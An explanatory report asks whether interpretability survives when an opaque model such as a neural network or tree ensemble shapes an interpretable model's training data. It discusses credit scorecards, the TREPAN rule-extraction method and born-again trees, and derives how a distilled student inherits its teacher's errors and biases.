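# Does Transparency Survive When an Opaque Model Shapes an Interpretable Model's Training Data?

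## What is a transparent model, and how can an opaque one shape it?

A machine-learning model takes in facts about a case, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as the risk that the borrower will default. It learns to do this from training data, which consists of earlier cases, each with its inputs (also called features) and usually a label that records how the case ended. A model is transparent when a person can read its whole fitted function, and opaque when people cannot follow its path from input to output. Engineers often use an opaque model to prepare the training data for a transparent one.

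According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be opaque because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, is opaque even when all its weights are public. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors and is opaque because it is proprietary. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model well enough if the company published it.

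By contrast, Rudin gives a transparent model that fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rate is similar to that of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

### What a reader can do with a transparent model

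Lenders have long used their own kind of transparent model, the scorecard. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes the classical way to build one. Analysts divide each input into ranges, or bins, and give each bin a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of all good borrowers who fall in the bin and the share of all bad borrowers who do. A bin with the same mix of good and bad borrowers as the whole population gets zero. The analysts then fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum that yields the log-odds of repayment, and rescale the result into points.

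Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, print a complete scorecard with 16 inputs, built on American home-equity credit lines. Here are the base points and three of the inputs:

| Input | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base | everyone | 385 |
| External risk estimate | up to 67.1 | −11 |
| | 67.1 to 72.6 | −2 |
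| | 72.6 to 81.3 | 5 |
| | above 81.3 | 14 |
| Average age of accounts, in months | up to 59.3 | −13 |
| | 59.3 to 80.4 | 0 |
| | above 80.4 | 8 |
| Percentage of revolving credit in use | above 59.4 | −13 |
| | 26.3 to 59.4 | −3 |
| | up to 26.3 | 8 |

A score of 500 stands for odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower keeps up with payments, and every 20 points double the odds. Take an applicant with a risk estimate of 70, accounts that are 50 months old on average, and a fifth of the available credit in use. The points come to 385 − 2 − 13 + 8 = 378. If the other thirteen inputs cancel out, the applicant stands 122 points below 500. That is 6.1 halvings of 50 to 1, or odds of about 0.73, which means a 58 percent risk of falling more than 90 days behind within two years. (The figure is less alarming than it looks, since 52 percent of the borrowers in this sample did.)

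*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency. The sum above illustrates one of them, simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently simulatable, since a long enough rule list is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

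Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A reader can look at the −13 for young accounts and ask whether a short credit history deserves it. Because the inputs must be explainable too, a linear model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, even if it has few terms.

Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution, but there is generally no such guarantee for deep networks. Some later writers use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical path from input to output. Under that definition, all three senses of transparency describe the finished model rather than its training.

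### Function and origin

Even Lipton's version does not cover the origin of the training data. A proof that training finds the one best-fitting scorecard holds for any column of labels, whether clerks recorded them or a neural network produced them. This report therefore distinguishes transparency of the function, where a reader can see what the model computes from its inputs, from transparency of origin, where a reader can see why the model came to compute that, including who or what made its training data.

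Lipton retells a well-known medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. Anyone who used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients lower priority. A reader could find the odd weight by looking at the function, but had to know how hospitals treated asthmatic patients to understand it.

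No opaque model influenced that data, and a doctor could supply the missing reason. When a neural network has shaped the data, the reason may lie in the network's parameters, where nobody can look it up.

### Four ways into the training data

Suppose a lender has trained a neural network to predict defaults. The network predicts them well, but neither the regulator nor the applicants can follow how. So the lender runs a large file of applicants through the network and fits a points-based scorecard to the predicted risks. The network is called the teacher and the scorecard the student, and training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The scorecard deducts 20 points for living in certain postal areas, which halves an applicant's estimated odds of repayment. Anyone can see the deduction, but they can't tell whether people in those areas defaulted more often or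 the network arrived at its estimate some other way, because the scorecard would be the same in either case.

Postal area is a sensitive input because, in a segregated city, it carries some information about an applicant's race. Lenders usually may not use race or gender in a scorecard, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes.

The lender is invented, but the method is in commercial use. FICO, the American company that computes its credit scores with sets of such scorecards, once had to model a home-equity portfolio in which only 0.2 percent of borrowers had defaulted. Many bins held too few defaults for a reliable weight of evidence. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes how analysts trained an ensemble of small decision trees, a type of model that can have tens of thousands of parameters, and then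 estimated each bin's weight of evidence from the ensemble's scores instead of from counts of good and bad borrowers. FICO found the resulting scorecards almost as predictive as the ensemble, and says a neural network would have been an equally good teacher.

In both cases the opaque model **supplies the labels**. The practice dates back to at least 1996, when Leo Breiman and Nong Shang fitted a single decision tree, the "born-again tree", to the predictions of a whole collection of trees (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026, *Residual-as-Teacher*). Real outcomes are noisy, and a good teacher model smooths the noise away, so a student trained on its predictions can end up better than one trained on the raw records. The student can also inherit the teacher's systematic errors. For the lender, this risk is greatest with people it once turned away. They have no repayment record, so the network's prediction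 is the only label they will ever have, and nothing in the files can contradict it.

An opaque model can also **generate the rows** of training data. In 2006, Cristian Bucila and colleagues studied how to produce artificial inputs for a teacher model to label, as part of their work on model compression. A lender with very few defaults on file might use a generative model to create several thousand synthetic applicants who default. The relationship between income and postal area in those rows then depends on the generator, so the points assigned to an area depend partly on synthetic applicants.

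Next, the opaque model may **fill in or compute the features**. Suppose many applicants leave their income blank and the network estimates it, partly from their address. Postal area then affects the score both directly and through estimated income, and a regulator who removes postal area from the scorecard removes only the direct effect.

Computed features are common in published work, and the table above may contain one. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the same home-equity data for a lending model that they call fully transparent. In their example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 33 receives 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points towards the predicted risk. The reader can check the sum, but the model takes the 33 as given. If the 33 comes from a proprietary score, of the kind that Chen and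 colleagues criticise, then a model described as fully transparent has an opaque model's output among its inputs. FICO's *Deep Dive* describes how to do this deliberately, by exporting features that a neural network has learned and using them to enhance scorecards.

Similarly, an opaque model can choose which inputs the readable model uses. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained a large tree ensemble on loan data, ranked its inputs by importance, and gave only the top ten to a readable model, reducing the number of inputs by 88.5 percent. The readable model performed about as well as the ensemble. A reader can inspect those ten inputs but can't tell from the model what happened to the rest.

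Finally, the opaque model can **determine which rows are kept**. If the lender's network screens applicants before anyone grants a loan, only those who pass will have a repayment record, so even a scorecard trained entirely on real outcomes learns from a population that the network selected. Even a simple screening rule is opaque if it is secret. The home-equity records come from people already screened as being at risk of default, and Chen and colleagues note that the data did not include the screening rule.

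Selection need not be all or nothing, either. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a fresh linear model for every new case and let an opaque teacher decide how much each training row counts. Row *j* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*d*), where

*d* = (teacher's prediction for row *j* − teacher's prediction for the new case)² / variance of the teacher's predictions.

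Rows for which the teacher predicts a similar outcome therefore dominate the fit. Craig and colleagues also add one artificial row, the new case with the teacher's prediction as its label. In a test on the fuel economy of cars, with a pretrained neural network as the teacher, the method reduced the squared error on unseen cars from 10.81 for an ordinary linear model to 5.59, close to the teacher's 5.25.

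Their settings also show how strongly the teacher influences the fit. For a typical car, the artificial row weighs about 0.17 times as much as all 235 real training cars together. As a safeguard, the method falls back on the ordinary linear model whenever the teacher fails to beat it in cross-validation. Still, the coefficients for a given car summarise a neighbourhood of similar cars, and one has to trust the teacher about which cars are similar.

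It can still be legitimate to use an opaque model when building a transparent one. Rudin, who wants black boxes kept out of high-stakes decisions, accepts their use for exploring data and setting a baseline. The four routes also differ in what a reader can check, because only some of them keep the real outcomes.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

The scorecard is a surrogate if the lender keeps using the teacher network to make decisions and uses the scorecard only to explain them. It is a replacement, as FICO's scorecards were, if the lender retires the network and uses the scorecard to make the decisions.

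The same 20 points mean different things in the two roles. If the network refuses an applicant, telling them that they lost 20 points for their postal area explains the scorecard's result, but the network may have refused them for another reason. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that most surrogates only have to agree with their teacher on a finite set of cases. Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and that one that always agreed would make the original unnecessary.

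When the scorecard replaces the network, the statement about the 20 points is true, because the points determine the decision. Disagreement with the network is no longer a fault in itself, since the scorecard will sometimes be right where the network is wrong. This is why *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, separately from accuracy, or agreement with the true outcome.

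The literature is careless about the difference. Distillation began as a way to get a faster and simpler substitute for a large model, and *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) explicitly borrows the technique for explanation instead. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) treats "global surrogate" and "distillation" as two names for the same thing. In *SAFE ML* (2019), the surrogate is the complex model that helps train the readable one, which reverses the usual meaning. The word "interpretable" can also mislead. *MaskTab* (2026) distils a large credit-scoring network into a smaller one that uses only interpretable features, but the student is still a neural network, so a reader can understand its inputs but not the function it computes from them.

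Many disputes about transparency come from this confusion. Rudin's argument against explanations applies to surrogates, but not to an interpretable model that replaces the opaque one. A lender can fairly answer it by saying that the scorecard now makes every decision and shows exactly how. But that doesn't explain why the scorecard deducts 20 points for certain postal areas, and the only complete explanation may be that the deduction reproduces the predictions of a neural network that is no longer in use.

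When people can follow every step of a model's arithmetic, but an opaque model helped make its training data, what can they still know about the decisions they receive? Can the opaque model's assumptions pass into the readable model unnoticed, without the scrutiny they would otherwise get?

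## Should an extracted rule match the network or the world?

Fitting a readable model to a network's predictions, as the lender did, is called rule extraction. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on the subject, date the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then faded, possibly because interest in neural networks did, but has revived in recent years.

The early motive for extracting rules was practical. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explanation. Their survey also gave the field its main categories and its criteria for a good set of rules. Those criteria conflict when the network is wrong about a case, because the extracted rule cannot match both the network and the correct answer. This conflict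 went unnoticed for nine years.

### Reading the network or querying it

Andrews and colleagues classified rule-extraction methods partly by how much they use the network's internals. A decompositional method uses the weights of each unit to write rules for that unit, then combines these into rules that run from the inputs to the output. A pedagogical method ignores the weights and learns rules from the network's answers to a set of cases. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

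*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a small example of reading rules from a network's weights. The network has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it answers yes when the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. If the first two inputs are true and the fifth is false, the sum is at least 10 whatever the others are, so "first and second and not fifth" is a valid rule. Without the condition on the fifth input, the sum could be as low as 6 and the rule would fail. Together with two more rules, "first and second and third" and "first and third and not fifth", it describes exactly what the network computes.

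When a network has hidden layers, decompositional methods usually have to assume that each hidden unit is either on or off, although hidden units often take values in between. The extracted rule sets also tend to grow with the size of the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

A pedagogical method avoids both problems but has to search more possible rules. With *n* yes-or-no inputs there are 3ⁿ rules of the kind above, because each input can appear as true, as false or not at all. For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion. The signs of a single unit's weights show which way each input pushes, so a method that uses the weights has only 2ⁿ rules to search, or about a million for 20 inputs.

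The lender's scorecard was extracted pedagogically, using only the network's predictions, so any network that made the same predictions would have produced the same scorecard, even if its internal workings were different. An analyst who extracts rules by decomposition can at least trace a rule back to particular weights.

The 1995 survey uses four criteria to judge rules, however they are extracted: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, measures fidelity and accuracy as shares of test cases. Rules are consistent if those from different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

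### How TREPAN turns a network into a tree

TREPAN ("trees parroting networks") is a pedagogical method that produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that assigns each case to a class. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik start from the fact that anyone with a trained network can query it about any case, including cases nobody has recorded.

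The algorithm begins by running the training examples through the network and replacing their labels with the network's answers. Craven writes in his thesis that "we treat the network's classifications as ground truth". The algorithm then builds the tree without using the real outcomes.

TREPAN then grows the tree one node at a time, a node being a point where cases either meet another test or receive their final class. It always expands the node where there is most fidelity to gain, which it measures as

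*f*(node) = share of cases that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

Suppose 30 percent of cases reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 80 percent of them. That node scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A node that 10 percent of cases reach, where the tree and network agree on 50 percent, scores 0.05, so it comes after the first.

Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of examples as the tree deepens, because every test divides up those that remain. To have enough for choosing a test at each node, TREPAN adds artificial examples, which the network labels. It draws each input's value at random from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests that lead to the node. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. One of their data sets covered only 303 heart patients, so about 700 of the 1,000 patients used to choose even the first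 test were artificial. Because TREPAN draws each input separately, some of these patients may combine values that no real patient has. The network's diagnoses of artificial patients can't be checked against medical records.

To build each test, TREPAN looks for the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries adding others to form an "*m*-of-*n*" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". It stops growing the tree at a node once the network gives nearly all the cases there the same class. To check this, it queries the network until there is less than a 5 percent chance that the most common class accounts for under 95 percent of cases. It also limits the whole tree to 15 tests to keep it readable.

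Besides the heart patients, Craven and Shavlik used the voting records of 435 members of Congress, with party as the class, and two DNA problems, finding promoters (468 examples) and finding protein-coding regions (20,000 examples). They compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learn trees directly from recorded outcomes. Like TREPAN, ID2-of-3 uses *m*-of-*n* tests. All figures are percentages on cases held back from training.

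| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

TREPAN's trees predicted real outcomes better than trees trained on those outcomes, although TREPAN's own training used none. The differences were statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. TREPAN's trees also had fewer tests. On the protein data, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests and C4.5's had 155, although TREPAN's tests contained 36 conditions in total.

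### Zhou's dilemma

Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity and accuracy side by side, as if a good tree should score well on both. Zhou showed that this is sometimes impossible. Write *R*(*x*) for the answer that the rules give on case *x*, *N*(*x*) for the network's answer, and *h*(*x*) for the correct one. Over a set of test cases,

fidelity = 1 − Pr[*R*(*x*) ≠ *N*(*x*)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[*R*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)].

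When the network gets a case wrong, rules that repeat its answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. If the network errs on 10 percent of cases, perfectly faithful rules are right 90 percent of the time, and perfectly accurate rules match the network 90 percent of the time.

The TREPAN figures allow a rough count of how often this happened. Each problem has two classes, so whenever the tree disagrees with a mistaken network, the tree is right. Such a correction counts once among the network's errors and once among the disagreements, which gives

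tree's errors = network's errors + disagreements − 2 × corrections.

On promoters, the network was wrong in 9.4 percent of cases, the tree disagreed with it in 14.3 percent, and the tree was wrong in 12.4 percent. The tree therefore corrected the network in about 5.7 percent of cases, or some 60 percent of the network's mistakes, but it made more new mistakes than it corrected. On heart disease, where fidelity was 94.1 percent, the network was wrong in 15.5 percent of cases and the tree corrected it in only 1.6 percent, repeating about nine in ten of its mistakes. Such a tree would suit someone studying the network better than a doctor diagnosing patients.

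Zhou had run into the problem with an algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003. Depending on its settings, it could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy or rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity, and the four criteria gave no reason to prefer either. Several researchers had also found that their extracted rules predicted new cases better than the network did. Raising the fidelity of such rules towards 100 percent would lower their accuracy towards the network's level.

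Zhou's remedy is to decide what the rules are for. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce a readable model that predicts well, with the network only as a tool, so the rules should not be judged on fidelity. When the aim is to understand the network, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks, accuracy should not count. These aims correspond to the replacement and the surrogate, respectively. Zhou even calls it undesirable for explanatory rules to be more accurate than the network, because they can't then show how it actually works.

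Zhou's advice to drop fidelity from the evaluation seems right for grading models, but it does not remove the network from the replacement's training data. A lender could follow the advice, publish only the scorecard's accuracy, and leave the regulator with no sign of how closely the scorecard tracks the network. The lender also can't measure accuracy for refused applicants, because they have no known outcomes, so for them it can measure only fidelity.

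### Models that act

Sixteen years later, Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, found that researchers in explainable AI were still mixing the two aims. Many trained on one measure and reported another. Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is "no coherent halfway point" between replacing a black box and interpreting it. The black box can still help train its replacement, as long as the replacement is ultimately judged by its performance on the task. It can label extra data, or pass on its uncertainty by supplying probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

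Bewley is concerned with agents, systems that take a series of actions in a changing environment, such as a program that drives a car. There is rarely a correct answer to compare an agent's action with, so the agent is judged by the total reward it collects over time. An agent can copy a good teacher almost perfectly and still collect little reward. In one of Bewley's earlier experiments, decision trees learned to imitate several car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9 percent of the actions in an unseen test set, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

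Copying can go wrong partly because small departures accumulate. A tree that steers slightly differently from the black box it copies soon reaches a stretch of road, or a speed, that the black box never encountered and that the tree's training data don't cover. The tree's fidelity therefore depends on the situations in which it is measured. Bewley distinguishes fidelity over the situations the black box meets, over those the tree meets when it drives, and over those selected because they matter for a particular question.

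This undermines some claims about the black box. Bewley cites a study that trained a tree on situations the tree encountered, proved that the tree was stable and robust, and offered the proof as evidence about the black box. If the tree and the black box encounter different situations, the proof may not apply to the black box.

A fidelity score can also make a tree look worse than it is. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether each lift should stop at a floor or continue. A tree with just four tests chose the same action as the network in about 90 percent of situations. Craven found that the disagreements clustered where the network rated stopping and continuing as almost equally good. The tree nearly always matched the network when it rated one action clearly higher.

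He saw something similar with a network that forecast whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The tree agreed with the network on only about 80 percent of days, but simulated trading on the tree's forecasts produced a profit curve very close to the network's. Most of the disagreements fell on days when the network predicted hardly any movement. The fidelity formula counts each of those days as heavily as a day with a strong forecast. In the lender's case, it counts an applicant close to the approval threshold the same as one the network scores far below it.

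### Trees that reproduce an ensemble exactly

Zhou's choice disappears if the student matches its teacher on every possible input, because the two then make the same mistakes and have the same accuracy. But Breiman and Shang's born-again tree only approximated its ensemble. According to *A Comparison of Single Tree Models* (Jiang, 2022), they made each artificial case for the tree to learn from by copying a random row of the original data and, half the time, replacing one of its entries with a value from another row. Most of each artificial row is therefore real, unlike in TREPAN.

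*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) converts a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, into a single tree that gives exactly the same answers. Every test in the forest compares one input variable with a threshold. Together, the thresholds divide the possible inputs into cells, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere within a cell. The task is to find the smallest tree that separates cells with different answers.

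Such a tree always exists. One can build it by attaching a copy of the forest's second tree to every leaf (end point) of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Its depth therefore need never exceed the sum of the trees' depths. For ten trees of depth three, this construction is 30 tests deep and can have 8¹⁰ leaves, more than a billion. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every forest. Vidal and Schiffer solve the problem for many data sets with dynamic programming, which finds the best trees for small regions of the input space and combines them into trees for larger regions.

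The resulting trees have far fewer than a billion leaves but are still large. On six data sets, forests of ten shallow trees had about 51 leaves in total. The shallowest single trees that exactly matched these forests averaged 567 leaves, and the one for a breast-cancer data set had 2,279. Minimising leaves instead of depth reduced the average to 227. Vidal and Schiffer also pruned branches that no training example reached, which left about 33 leaves, but a pruned tree may differ from the forest on new cases. Suknaic (2021), in *Approximate Born Again tree ensembles*, later returned to trees that only approximate the ensemble.

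Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't apply to an exact tree, because whatever the tree shows about a decision is also true of the forest, and the tree can replace the forest. The explanation for a single applicant is manageable, since a path through one of the minimum-depth trees averages at most about nine tests. The whole function is harder to read when it has several hundred leaves, and nothing in the tree distinguishes the leaves that reproduce the forest's errors from the others.

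### Do extracted trees beat trees trained on the data?

An opaque teacher is easier to defend if it improves the readable model, and TREPAN's results suggest that it can. In his thesis, Craven extended the comparison to six classification problems and used improved versions of the algorithms. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six problems and more accurate than the enhanced ID2-of-3's on five.

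But Craven chose these problems because networks did better on them than trees, reasoning that there is otherwise little point in extracting rules from a network. Vidal and Schiffer also picked data sets on which random forests beat single trees. These experiments show that a student can gain some of its teacher's advantage, but not how often a teacher has one. On the Broward County records, for instance, Rudin's short rule list predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS without a teacher.

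The gain in accuracy can also come with trees that are harder to read. On promoters, in the thesis version of the experiment, TREPAN's trees contained 105.5 references to inputs on average, compared with 7.0 for C4.5's. Accuracy rose from 85.0 to 87.4 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Jiang compares trees with the same depth limit. The teacher was BART, an ensemble that adds up the predictions of many small trees. The six data sets were small, with 167 to 1,030 cases each. Born-again trees had significantly lower error than trees from CART, the standard direct method, on all six data sets at depth three and on five of six at depths four and five. They also usually had more leaves.

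Jiang also included a direct method, which uses no teacher but searches more thoroughly than CART. CART chooses one test at a time and never revisits its choices, whereas this evolutionary algorithm starts with many random trees, mutates and recombines them, and keeps the best. At depth three, the born-again trees were significantly better than the evolutionary trees on three data sets and significantly worse on the other three. At greater depths, they won three and lost two. The evolutionary trees tended to do better on the larger data sets. At least part of the born-again trees' advantage over CART may therefore be due to CART's poor search, in which case a lender could get much of that advantage by using a better algorithm on recorded outcomes.

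Results for newer methods are mixed. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) compares three extraction methods with directly trained trees on ten data sets. On average, an ordinary decision tree separated the classes better than two of the methods: FBTs, which condense an ensemble into one tree, and a method that extracts rules with the help of a neural network. It did worse than the third, RuleCOSI+, which condenses an ensemble into a list of rules.

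RuleCOSI+ also had the fewest rules, but they were hard to use. Each rule in a rule list applies only to cases that every earlier rule has missed, so to see why a case fell under the fourth rule, a reader has to check the first three as well. The study therefore proposes measuring complexity as the average number of conditions behind each decision, weighted by how many training cases each rule covers. By that measure, RuleCOSI+ was more complex than the other methods, and the ordinary decision tree was among the simplest.

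Whether extraction is worthwhile seems to depend on the data. *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction* reports that a few characteristics of a data set can predict whether the extracted model is likely to be accurate, and that the form of the rules makes a large difference. A lender with records of real defaults can also test this directly by training a second scorecard on the recorded outcomes and comparing it with the extracted one on borrowers not used to train either.

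## How much of the opaque model's error does the student inherit?

A lender may know only how often the network that labelled a new scorecard's training data is right, and how often the scorecard agrees with the network. Together, these two rates limit how often the scorecard can be wrong.

### Limits from accuracy and fidelity

Let *t* be the teacher's error rate, *s* the student's error rate, and *d* the rate at which the two disagree, all measured on the same cases. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher gave the same wrong answer or the two disagree, so *s* can't exceed *t* + *d*. In the same way, whenever the teacher is wrong, either the student is wrong too or they disagree, so *t* can't exceed *s* + *d*. And whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so *d* can't exceed *s* + *t*. Putting these together gives

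|*t* − *d*| ≤ *s* ≤ *t* + *d*.

If the teacher is 90 percent accurate and fidelity is 95 percent, the student's accuracy lies between 85 and 95 percent. It reaches 95 if every disagreement corrects one of the teacher's mistakes, and falls to 85 if every disagreement is a new mistake. The same calculation puts the accuracy of TREPAN's heart-disease trees between 78.6 and 90.4 percent, and their measured accuracy was 81.8 percent. Higher fidelity narrows the range around the teacher's own accuracy. A student with 99 percent fidelity to a teacher that is 80 percent accurate can be at most 81 percent accurate.

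For the people a lender has refused, *t* is unknown, so the student's error rate is also unknown, even if its fidelity is perfect. The figures are also averages. If the student and teacher disagree on 5 percent of all applicants, those disagreements could all fall within a group that makes up one tenth of applicants, and the two models would disagree on half of that group.

### What a linear student copies

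Error rates count wrong yes-or-no answers, but someone reading a scorecard looks at the points. Suppose that borrowers in two postal areas, A and B, both have a true default risk of 10 percent, and that the lender's network predicts 10 percent in area A and 16 percent in area B. With a cutoff of 50 percent for predicting default, the network predicts that everyone will repay. A model that predicted the true risks would give the same answers, and both would be right 90 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor fidelity would reflect the extra 6 percentage points in area B.

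The coefficients do show them. Take the simplest readable student, a linear regression fitted by least squares, and call the same regression trained on real outcomes the outcome model. Write *X* for the table of inputs, *y* for the recorded outcomes and *e* for the teacher's errors, so that the teacher's predictions are *y* + *e*. Least squares turns any column of labels *v* into the coefficients (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*v*. Replacing *y* with *y* + *e* therefore gives

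student's coefficients = outcome model's coefficients + (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*e*.

The last term is the result of regressing the teacher's error on the inputs. The equation is exact for any teacher if both models use the same rows.

With postal area as the only input, the last term is the teacher's average error in area B minus its average error in area A. The student's coefficient for area B is therefore 0.06, while the outcome model's is 0, apart from chance variation in who defaults. On a scorecard where 20 points double the odds of repayment, the difference between 10 and 16 percent is about 16 points.

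Statisticians know the formula from work on mismeasured outcomes. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) derives it for regressions on a proxy outcome, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) applies it to language models that stand in for people in behavioural experiments. In the second paper's example, the model's predictions are slightly too high for half of the people and slightly too low for the other half. The errors average to zero, but the slope shifts by the full difference between the two halves' errors. Likewise, a network that overestimated default rates by 3 points in area B and underestimated them by 3 in area A would get the lender's overall default rate exactly right and still produce a coefficient of 0.06.

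According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), labels can be more than 90 percent accurate and still bias a later regression. Different language models also make different errors, so researchers who use different models to label the same texts can get different coefficients, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out. By the same logic, two lenders with identical customers but different networks could publish different deductions for area B.

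The student's coefficient can also look far more certain than it is. With 1,000 borrowers in each area, the outcome model's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.013, because each borrower either defaults or repays. The network gives every applicant in area B exactly 16 percent, so the student fits its labels perfectly and its coefficient of 0.06 has a standard error of zero. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same two problems, biased coefficients and misleading uncertainty, when analysts treat predictions as observations.

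Mixing real outcomes into the labels reduces the error the student inherits. If each label is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the real outcome and 1 − *w* on the teacher's prediction, the student inherits a fraction 1 − *w* of the last term. Equal weights would cut the coefficient for area B to 0.03. *PCoreSet* (2025) proves that, for classifiers that learn from vision-language models, true labels similarly pull the student's predictions away from the teacher's biases in proportion to their weight.

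### Errors that the student cannot express

A student can inherit only the errors that its form can represent. Suppose the student has two yes-or-no inputs, living in area B and having a short credit history. Each is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. The network's predictions are 6 points too high for people with both characteristics or neither, and 6 points too low for people with exactly one. These errors average to zero within each area and within each credit-history group. An additive student, which gives each input a fixed number of points, therefore ends up with the same coefficients as the outcome model, even though the network was wrong about every applicant. A decision tree with two levels of tests could reproduce the whole error.

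Such complete cancellation needs a special pattern. More often, a simple student keeps part of the error and moves it to other people. Suppose the network adds 6 points only for people in area B with short histories and is right about everyone else. The best additive fit adds 3 points for area B, adds 3 for a short history and takes 1.5 off everyone:

| Applicant | Network's error, in percentage points | Error the student inherits |
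|---|---|---|
| Area B, short history | +6 | +4.5 |
| Area B, long history | 0 | +1.5 |
| Area A, short history | 0 | +1.5 |
| Area A, long history | 0 | −1.5 |

The student's error is smaller than the network's for the first group and larger for the other three. People who read the student model would see a penalty on all residents of area B, though the network penalised only half of them.

### Why more data does not help

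Adding more applicants to the training data makes a student's coefficients more precise, but if the network labels them all, the coefficient for area B only converges on 0.06. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a general version of this result for one family of models and propose a way to avoid the problem.

In this set-up, the teacher learns from cases with recorded outcomes, and the student has to predict the outcomes of other cases, for which only the inputs are recorded. The two sets may contain different mixes of cases, which is called covariate shift, but cases with the same inputs must have the same expected outcome in both sets.

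They call ordinary distillation "soft matching". Their alternative, residual-as-teacher, has the teacher predict the student's errors instead of the outcomes. The method starts with a rough student, computes its errors on the cases with recorded outcomes, and trains the teacher to predict those errors from the inputs. The teacher then estimates the student's errors on the unlabelled cases. The method corrects the student's predictions by those estimates, refits the student to the corrected values, and repeats until nothing changes.

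A toy case shows why this helps. Suppose a teacher recovers only 80 percent of any pattern it is trained on. If the true value is 10, a student that copies the teacher learns 8, however many cases it sees. Under residual-as-teacher, a student that starts at 0 is 10 too low. The teacher estimates the shortfall at 8, so the student moves to 8. The teacher then estimates the remaining shortfall of 2 at 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92. Each correction is too small, but the corrections continue as long as any error remains, so the student approaches 10.

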